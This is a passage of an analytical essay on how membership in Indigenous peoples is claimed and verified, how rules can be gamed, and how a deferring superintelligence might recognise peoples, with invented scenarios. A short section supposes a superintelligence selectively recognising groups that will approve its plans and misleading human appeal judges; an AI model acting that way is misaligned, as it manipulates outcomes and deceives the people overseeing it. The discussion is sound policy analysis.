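| Growth from people who name themselves | Hard | Impossible | Easy | Hard |

"Easy" means that a computer can work out whether an attack within the outsider's budget exists, in time that grows moderately with the number of people. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

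Self-identification appears to be the rule most resistant to manipulation by adding or deleting people, but only because a person's own claim is all that counts. An outsider cannot get someone into the group by adding voters, and doesn't need to, because that person can get in by claiming to be a member. Under Kasher's rule, deleting the one person who refuses to name a candidate gets the candidate in, because the remaining vote is unanimous.

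Under a consent rule with t at 1, removing people never makes anyone else a member, because it adds no supporters, but it can make others lose their membership. In the example with s at 10, each member of the real community has exactly ten votes. If an agency takes one of them away as a child and the threshold stays the same, the other nine have only nine votes each and lose their membership, while the impostors are unaffected.

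NP-hardness probably offers little protection against an attack in practice, although Junker says it offers at least some. It describes the worst cases of a problem as it grows, and many real cases are small or simple. When s is 16, each impostor needs one more vote, so bribing a single bystander to name all 15 is obviously enough. Where the choice is less obvious, an attacker who can bribe up to two of 100 people has only 5,050 selections to test. For consent rules, working out whom to add or bribe is also manageable when the attacker wants to get only a few people in, however large the society is.

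Hardness also concerns finding an attack that fits a limited budget, and a mining company that wants friendly voters may not mind overpaying. Under a consent rule with t = 1, an outsider whose candidates already claim membership never has to bribe more than s people, since s bribed people can all name every candidate. A high threshold therefore helps by making an attack expensive. With s = 51, the impostors would need 36 bystanders instead of one, but the real community would need 41.

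### When a false claim pays

A claimant who faces an examiner instead of a vote has a simpler calculation. Let p be the chance that the examiner accepts a false claim, B the benefit of acceptance, C the cost of applying and F the penalty for rejection. The false claim pays when

pB > C + (1 − p)F.

Solving for p shows that it pays when p is greater than (C + F)/(B + F).

Suppose membership is worth $50,000 over a lifetime, an application costs $500 and there is no penalty. A false claim then pays on average if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the claimant spends $500 for an expected return of $5,000. A penalty of $5,000 for every rejected application raises the break-even chance to 10 per cent, and a penalty of $20,000 raises it to about 29 per cent.

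Honest claimants face the same calculation. A woman whose family records burned may have only a 25 per cent chance of proving a true claim. She should apply if there is no penalty, but a $20,000 penalty may deter her, because her expected benefit of $12,500 is less than the $15,500 she can expect to pay in costs and penalties. The examiner would never learn of this wrongful exclusion, because it would not appear in any count of rejections.

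Punishing proven deceit is better than punishing failure to prove a claim. If an investigation exposes half of the rejected false claimants as forgers, a $10,000 fine for forgery deters them as much as a $5,000 penalty for every rejection. The woman with the burned records would risk only her $500. The fine would not deter people who sincerely believe a mistaken family story, but they don't deserve to be fined.

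Raising the cost of applying is a poor substitute. Under the American acknowledgment procedure, a petition can cost a group millions of dollars. Spending $3 million is worthwhile for a group that hopes to open a casino worth $100 million if its chance of success is above 3 per cent. A poor tribe with an 80 per cent chance may be unable to raise the money.

### Why a good check can admit many false claims

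The number of false claims accepted depends on who applies as well as on how good the check is. The table shows how an examiner who accepts 90 per cent of true claims and rejects 90 per cent of false ones would decide 1,000 claims, depending on how many are true.

| True claims among 1,000 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
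| 900 | 810 | 10 | about 1% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | about 68% |

The examiner is equally careful in every row. But when only 100 claims are true and 900 are false, the examiner accepts as many false claims as true ones, despite a small error rate on the false ones. So a rule that worked well when membership brought mostly contempt can fail once membership brings money, even if nobody relaxes the rule, because the money attracts more false claims.

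A second check of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. It would reduce the 180 accepted claims in the third row to 81 true claims and 9 false ones, but it would also raise the number of wrongly rejected true claims from 10 to 19. If both examiners relied on the same forged genealogy, the second would catch almost nothing the first had missed, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as neighbours' testimony.

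The share of rejections that are wrong differs from the share of genuine members who are rejected. In the third row, the first examiner rejects 820 claims and is wrong about 10 of them, or about 1 per cent, but those 10 are a tenth of all the people who really belonged. Likewise, knowing that 4 per cent of reassessed Qalipu applicants turned out to qualify is not enough to work out what share of genuine members the original rule had excluded.

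### Why weights invite groups to split

Recognition can also give a group weight in a shared decision, in which case the number of groups matters. One vote per group would give the 900 Osk as much weight as a people of nine million, while one vote per person would give them almost none. A tempting compromise is to weight each group by the square root of its population, so that a people of 10,000 would have a weight of 100 and a people of 100 would have a weight of 10.

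But if the people of 10,000 registers as 100 groups of 100, those groups have a combined weight of 1,000. Splitting multiplies their influence by ten, although the people and their opinions are the same. With one vote per group, splitting would multiply it by 100. Nepal's list of Indigenous groups created a similar incentive to split.

Weights that grow faster than headcount have the opposite effect. If weight were the square of headcount, two groups of 100 would have a combined weight of 20,000 if separate and 40,000 if merged. A large people would then gain by counting a small neighbour as part of itself, whether or not the neighbour agreed.

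Only one kind of weight avoids both problems. Let w(n) be the weight of a group with n members, and suppose that it depends on nothing but headcount. If splitting a group into parts of a and b members never pays, w(a) + w(b) cannot be more than w(a + b). If merging the parts never pays, it cannot be less. The two must therefore be equal for every a and b:

w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b).

It follows that w(2) = 2w(1), w(3) = w(2) + w(1) = 3w(1), and so on. In general, w(n) = n × w(1), so weight must be proportional to headcount. Proportional weights do remove the gain, since the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole.

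The drawback is that the group no longer adds any weight of its own. The 900 Osk have a total weight of 900 × w(1), the same as 900 separate individuals. They may still gain by voting together, but so may any 900 people who form a party. To give a small people more weight than its headcount alone would, a parliament or an AI system has to use some other fact about the group and check that fact.

It could check whether the groups are really separate, for instance by asking whether each had its own institutions before the weights existed. That would stop 100 groups that exist only on paper, but it would not settle an honest disagreement like the one between the north-shore Osk and the rest. It could also attach the right to a place instead of a headcount. If the Osk have the right to decide what happens to their lake, dividing into ten peoples gives them no more say over it, because there is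 still only one lake.

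## Group claims before a deferring superintelligence

A superintelligence would need some way to recognise the Osk as a people before it could respect their right to decide what happens to their lake. The best-known proposals for whose wishes such a system should follow do not provide one, because they count individuals.

### Whose wishes the proposals count

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an early and influential proposal, would have a superintelligence do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. The system would model each living person's mind, predict how that person's wishes would change, and act on the wishes that many people would then share. Suppose an Osk elder approves a dam because an engineer wrongly told her that the fish would survive. If she would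 refuse the dam knowing that the fish would die, the system would count her as refusing it. Where it could not predict what people would want, it would leave their options open. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which humanity's predicted wishes could later replace.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives every living person equal weight, including members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, but it counts them as individuals, not as tribes. The dead have no weight, because "everyone alive" is a simple rule that rival builders could agree on, and the living could still choose to honour the wishes of the dead. A state that had reduced a people's numbers would therefore face less opposition from them. If eviction and disease cut the Osk from 9,000 to 900, for example, their combined weight would fall to a tenth of what it was.

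In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also asked whose wishes to include. His doubtful cases included embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds, all of them individuals.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed aligning powerful institutions and AI systems with the "will of humanity", which they represent as a table with a row for each living person and a column for each possible feature of the future, such as a limit on global temperature. Each cell records how well that feature matches what that person wants. They took no position on how to combine the rows into a decision. The Osk's control of their lake could be a column for everyone on earth to rate, but the Osk as a people could not have a row. For a system that affects only part of humanity, such as a local government,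 Konya and colleagues would use the rows of the individuals it affects.

Other researchers do train AI models to match named groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used American survey answers to adapt four language models to 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. None of these groups is a people. The training favoured each group's most common answer to a question, which excluded minority views within the group. They also left out any question that 30 or fewer members of a group had answered. This cutoff is statistically sound, but it would exclude most small peoples. A random survey of 10,000 people in a country of ten million would reach, on average, about one of the 900 Osk.

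Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, came closer to a concept of peoplehood. They described a community as a stable group whose members share ways of preventing and resolving conflict, and they warned that pursuing alignment could lead one group to impose its values on others. But their description would also fit a well-run online forum. They offered it to explain how people manage to live together, not to decide which groups hold rights.

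The two versions of coherent extrapolated volition, the table of human wishes, and the training on survey groups all lack a test of whether a group that claims to be a people is one. Developers who wanted a system to defer to peoples would have to take a test from international law or write their own.

*Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) sets out demands that would apply to such a system. It is a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and it also covers the impact of AI. The study attributes inaccurate official figures partly to a lack of respect for self-identification. It also sets out a right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, including data on their languages, lands and genes, and applies free, prior and informed consent to data. A company that wanted to train a model on recordings of Osk stories would therefore have to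 seek the Osk's consent first. But because the right belongs to Indigenous peoples, the company would still have to know which groups those are.

### The case for counting only individuals

There are good reasons to do without group rights altogether. Builders who give rights to groups must decide which groups exist and who belongs to them, whereas a person exists whether or not anyone recognises her. If weight depends only on headcount, a people gains nothing by splitting, and nobody loses her say because a council turned her down. Dana's wishes, and those of an Osk who disagreed with the council, would count as much as any Osk fisher's. This kind of equality is already common in auctions, where the rules typically take no account of who the bidders are (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

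Yudkowsky's essay suggests another reason to start without group rights. He preferred a joint decision by all of humanity to a system that granted each person's wishes separately, because humanity could later choose to give individuals more control, but individuals acting separately could not undo a badly designed system. Builders could likewise start by counting everyone together as individuals and let humanity add vetoes for peoples later.

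But the majority would then have to vote to give up power over other people's land, and voters have rarely been eager to share power. *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman 2022) includes a paper in which Robert Goodin recalls that the middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 were in no hurry to extend it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting procedure, because he expected to get at least three in ten wrong and thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself, but a people of 900 would have almost no influence over whether that bill included rights for peoples.

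Small peoples would also nearly always lose votes about their own lands. Suppose nine million people in the lowlands would gain slightly from damming the Osk's lake. If each person has one vote, the 900 Osk lose.

Counting how strongly people feel would help the Osk somewhat. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying it out. Later in the same essay he made these rules optional, because they could also block improvements to the system. Even with these rules, the Osk would not reliably be safe. There are 10,000 lowlanders for every Osk, so each Osk would have to lose more than 10,000 times as much as the average lowlander gains. That may be true if the gain is a slightly lower electricity bill, but probably not if the dam would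 protect the lowlanders' homes from floods.

The Osk would also have to win every vote, because a dam is hard to undo. If they had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each proposal, and the votes were independent, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of defeating ten in a row.

Letting everyone who lives around the lake decide would exclude the lowland majority without any test of peoplehood. But a mining company could then bring in 1,000 workers and outvote the Osk, while Osk the state had already removed would have no vote. In another paper in Bowman's collection, Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that exiles who have a stake in how their political community fares should have a say. Her principle would help the removed Osk, but someone would first have to decide that the Osk are a political community.

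### Three claimants for one kind of veto

The following scenario is an invention, and so are the four designs for handling it and the verdicts on them. A superintelligence plans the public works of a large country. Every group that it accepts as an Indigenous people gets a veto over changes to its territory. Three groups apply:

- The Marl are 600 people who descend from the fishers of a river delta. Sixty years ago the state evicted them, burned their parish registers and banned their language from schools. Half have since moved back, and the rest live in four towns. A council of elders still settles disputes among families in both places.
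- The Delta Heritage Association has 5,000 members in cities across the country. Nearly all of them descend from one Marl woman who married a merchant 300 years ago. They founded the association the year after the government announced the veto.
- Highfold is a village of 400 people in the hills above the delta. Its founders came from the capital 70 years ago. Their grandchildren have their own assembly and customs, and sincerely believe that the founders descended from the first inhabitants of the hills. They did not.

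The association claims the same delta as the Marl, while Highfold claims only its own valley. If the right criterion is descent from a society that lived on the land before the present state, together with a community that has lasted since then, the Marl should get the veto and the other two should not.

| Design | The Marl | Heritage Association | Highfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's word | Veto | Veto | Veto |
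| The AI's own check | Depends on the criterion | Depends on the criterion | Depends on the criterion |
| Peer challenge | Veto if neighbours are honest | No veto | Veto if nobody objects |
| Standing for all, weight by evidence, appeal | Pause, then veto if the evidence is good enough | Hearing | Hearing |

Taking each claimant's word would greatly help the Marl, who would not have to prove anything from registers that the state burned. But the association would get a veto over the delta too. If the Marl wanted to reopen a silted channel so that more families could return, the association could block them to keep the delta as a bird reserve. A veto that any group can get by asking would also attract more claimants. If five groups held vetoes and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a project, the project would have about one chance in three of going ahead. Many vetoes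 would therefore help people who want the land left as it is more than an evicted people that needs to rebuild.

Suppose the system checks every claim and makes no factual mistakes. It uses old aerial photographs, merchants' letters and recordings of elders to establish that the Marl lived in the delta before the state existed and have remained one community. It confirms the ancestor the association claims, and it finds that nobody in Highfold descends from the early inhabitants of the hills. The outcome still depends on which of these facts it treats as decisive.

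| Criterion | The Marl | Heritage Association | Highfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from earlier inhabitants | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A single settled community on the land today | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Descent and a lasting community | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

The archives give no reason to prefer the third criterion to the others. It was an assumption of the scenario, and the builders of a real system would have to choose it or leave the choice to the AI.

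Under peer challenge, the system would publish the claims and ask other Indigenous peoples to vouch for them or object. The Tarn, an undisputed people next to the delta, remember the Marl and have never met anyone from the association. If they say so, the system needs neither archives nor ancestry tests. But the Tarn have fished the empty part of the delta since the eviction and would lose those grounds if the Marl got a veto, so they might keep quiet about what they remember. They might also leave Highfold's claim unchallenged, because its people are good neighbours and the Tarn do not want the valley. If the state had scattered the Tarn as well, there might be nobody left who remembers the Marl.

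An AI could run peer challenge better than the UN's working group did in Geneva. It could notify every people in its own language, allow six months for replies, as the Rehoboth Basters' law did, and ask objectors which criterion the claimant fails. It could also publish what each objector stands to gain.

The fourth design separates the right to be heard from the right to veto. Any group that identifies itself as a people gets standing, which means it receives notice of plans, can submit evidence and must get a reasoned answer. Stronger evidence gives the group more power, from a right to reply, to a right to delay irreversible works, to a veto. A group that disagrees with the result can appeal to a body that the system does not control.

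The Marl would soon get a delay, because their elders' testimony fits the state's own eviction orders, and those orders would also explain the missing registers. The association could argue on the birds' behalf, but one ancestor from 300 years ago would not strengthen its case. Highfold could argue for control of its valley on other grounds, as a village that has governed itself for 70 years.

A delay makes sense even for a doubtful claim if the delay costs little compared with the damage it would prevent. If a year's delay costs 2 million dollars and draining the delta would cost a genuine people 50 million, the delay is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than a 4 per cent chance of being true. Money is a poor measure of the loss of a homeland, but a higher figure would only lower the threshold. To prevent claimants from filing one claim after another, the system could allow one delay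 per project for each stretch of land and require claimants to file all claims during it.

This is the best of the four designs for these claimants, though it has serious weaknesses. If the Marl's evidence stayed thin, they might spend years with only a right to delay and never get the veto they deserve. A people that never applied would get nothing, so the system would also need a way to find groups without allies, like the Lauje farmers in Sulawesi. Human judges on the appeal body might not be able to tell when a superintelligence was misleading them.

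### Whether the AI should check claims

An AI check could correct many faults of the checks that states run, such as the cost and delay of American petitions for recognition. A superintelligence could search every archive in every language, as thoroughly for a group of 600 as for one of 60,000. It could apply the same standard to every claimant and reopen a case whenever new evidence appeared. This could determine whether a people like the Marl is recognized.

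These advantages concern facts, but the system would still need a criterion. It could try to predict which criterion people would choose if they knew more, but Yudkowsky pointed out that some questions of this kind are circular. One can ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more, but not how she would define it if she were wiser, because the second question already assumes a definition. Similarly, the system cannot ask the world's Indigenous peoples to define "Indigenous people" unless it already knows which groups to ask. It could ask all of humanity, but then the majority would write the definition. Starting with peoples whose status nobody disputes is more promising, although they might reject new claimants.

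A ruler who decides which peoples it must obey could also choose the ones likely to approve its plans, which would be more troubling. The superintelligence in the scenario plans public works, and every veto it grants makes that harder. Suppose 40 groups have borderline claims, and half would approve most projects while the other half would refuse them. The system could recognize 18 of the 20 cooperative groups and only 8 of the others, and still give a plausible reason for each rejection.

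Publishing acceptance rates would expose such a pattern but would not prove bias. A group that a state has treated badly may have fewer records and also be less willing to cooperate, so an unbiased check could produce the same figures. It would be safer to give the check to a separate system that does not plan projects or have access to the claimants' views on them. But a superintelligence could probably infer a group's views from its history, which is a strong reason to have appeals and peer testimony as well.

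Existing proposals include ways to screen whose wishes count. Arbital considers what to do if most of humanity turned out to be selfish enough to endorse slavery. In one possible safeguard, the system would predict what the people who contributed to the project would want and give them a yes-or-no vote on the outcome. If they voted no, it would start again without the parts of people's predicted decision-making that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had the power. The aim is reasonable, but few of the contributors are likely to belong to small peoples, and a careless designer might mistake the Marl's insistence on the final say over their delta for disregard of everyone else.

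Checking identity also requires intrusive data. Ancestry tests reveal facts about a person's relatives as well as the person, and a genetic database of the Marl could help a hostile government find them. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reports that Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse. It also reports that many Indigenous women in Cameroon give birth in the forest, which makes it hard to obtain birth certificates. A system that relied on official records would miss their children, and using genetic tests to identify them would require consent.

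Consent raises another circular problem. If the Marl have a right to control their data because they are an Indigenous people, the system would have to decide whether they are one before it could tell whose permission it needed to investigate that question. It could avoid this by treating every claimant as a people for the purpose of consent, which would do little harm even if the claim proved false. It should also not count a refusal as evidence against the group, since people with a sound claim may have the best reasons to distrust a register. The state's eviction orders and the Tarn's testimony could settle the Marl's case without DNA evidence.

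Yudkowsky mentioned that a system might work from a complete readout of a person's brain state. Some builders might hope to use this instead of archives. It could expose a forger who knew his family tree was false, but it would not help with Highfold, where everyone believes the claim.

It would not help for long with the association either. Suppose its founders joined because they wanted influence over the delta, and then held festivals, learned some words of Marl and told their children that they belonged to an ancient people. Thirty years later, the children would sincerely believe it. The reward would have produced the belief without anyone telling a lie that a machine could detect. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a related point in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, where they say that political preferences depend on the setting in which people make a decision. A veto over the delta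 would similarly be part of the setting in which the association's members decide who they are.

Punishment can also change what people believe about themselves. A Marl mother in one of the four towns might have told her children that they were ordinary townspeople so that nobody would bully them. The children would now deny being Marl, and they would pass a test of sincerity.

Predicting what people would believe if they knew more would solve part of this problem. Some people in Highfold would give up their claim if they learned where their founders came from, and some of the townspeople would want to meet their cousins in the delta. But the association's members already know the facts of their ancestry, and no further fact would settle their disagreement with the Marl about how much one distant ancestor matters.

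### Protecting interests whoever holds them

A system could avoid most of these checks by protecting what a group's members need, whether or not the group is a people. Anyone who had fished a lake for many years could keep fishing it, and any community that wanted schools in its own language could have them. Highfold could keep its homes and its assembly without making any claim about its ancestors. The other settlers who received eviction notices in Kenya's Mau Forest along with the Ogiek would have had some protection too.

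In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend fixed limits of this general kind, though for a different purpose. They want AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever any group prefers, and to adapt to different values only within those limits. Builders could add land use and language to such a list, but they would have to be careful. Even with the lawfulness requirement, a system that simply followed national law could help enforce evictions like that of the Ogiek, whose claim failed in a Kenyan land court. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that unjust laws are a separate problem.

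Protecting interests would reduce the temptation to make false claims. Suppose that control of the valley is worth 100,000 dollars to Highfold, applying costs 3,000 and there is no penalty for a false claim. The claim pays if its chance of success is above 3 per cent. If Highfold already has protection worth 70,000, control adds only 30,000, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The association's members would have as much reason to claim as before, because they neither live in the delta nor use it.

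The first drawback is that the Osk lose some self-government. If the system protects their fishing, it decides that fishing is what they need. The Osk might prefer to close the fishery and build hotels, or to lease part of the shore to a mine. With a veto, they could make that choice even if the system thought it unwise, but with only protected interests, they would have to persuade the system to change the list of what it protects.

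If the Osk have the right to choose their own institutions, as the UN Declaration provides, a superintelligence should ask their council what they want, even if it claims it could predict this better than the council could. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group's will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it, and they warn against treating AI summaries of collective opinion as binding decisions. A private poll of 900 Osk and a week of argument in their council could produce different answers, and the difference would not be a measurement error.

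The problem becomes more urgent if the system predicts what people would want after more knowledge and reflection. Suppose it predicted that most young Osk would choose to live in the capital if they knew more about the world. It could treat the council's refusal of a dam as a mistake that future Osk would regret. Yudkowsky wanted such distant predictions to count for much less when they favoured an action than when they warned against one, which would help the council. But the system would still treat expected assimilation as a reason to override a people that had not yet assimilated.

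Second, a rule that protects present use would weaken redress. It would protect the Tarn, who now fish the empty part of the delta, but do nothing for the Marl in the four towns. The more thoroughly a state had removed a people, the fewer of their interests the rule would protect. The system could compensate individuals, as Danish courts did after the Uummannaq relocation, but individual payments cannot restore the authority that the Marl's council lost over the delta.

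The system could combine the two approaches by protecting homes, livelihoods and languages for everyone from the start, and requiring evidence of peoplehood only when a group asked for control of territory or the return of what a state had taken. Highfold would have most of what it needs, and the returned Marl would be safe from another eviction. The Marl would still have to wait for a decision, based on the evidence, on their claim to govern the delta.
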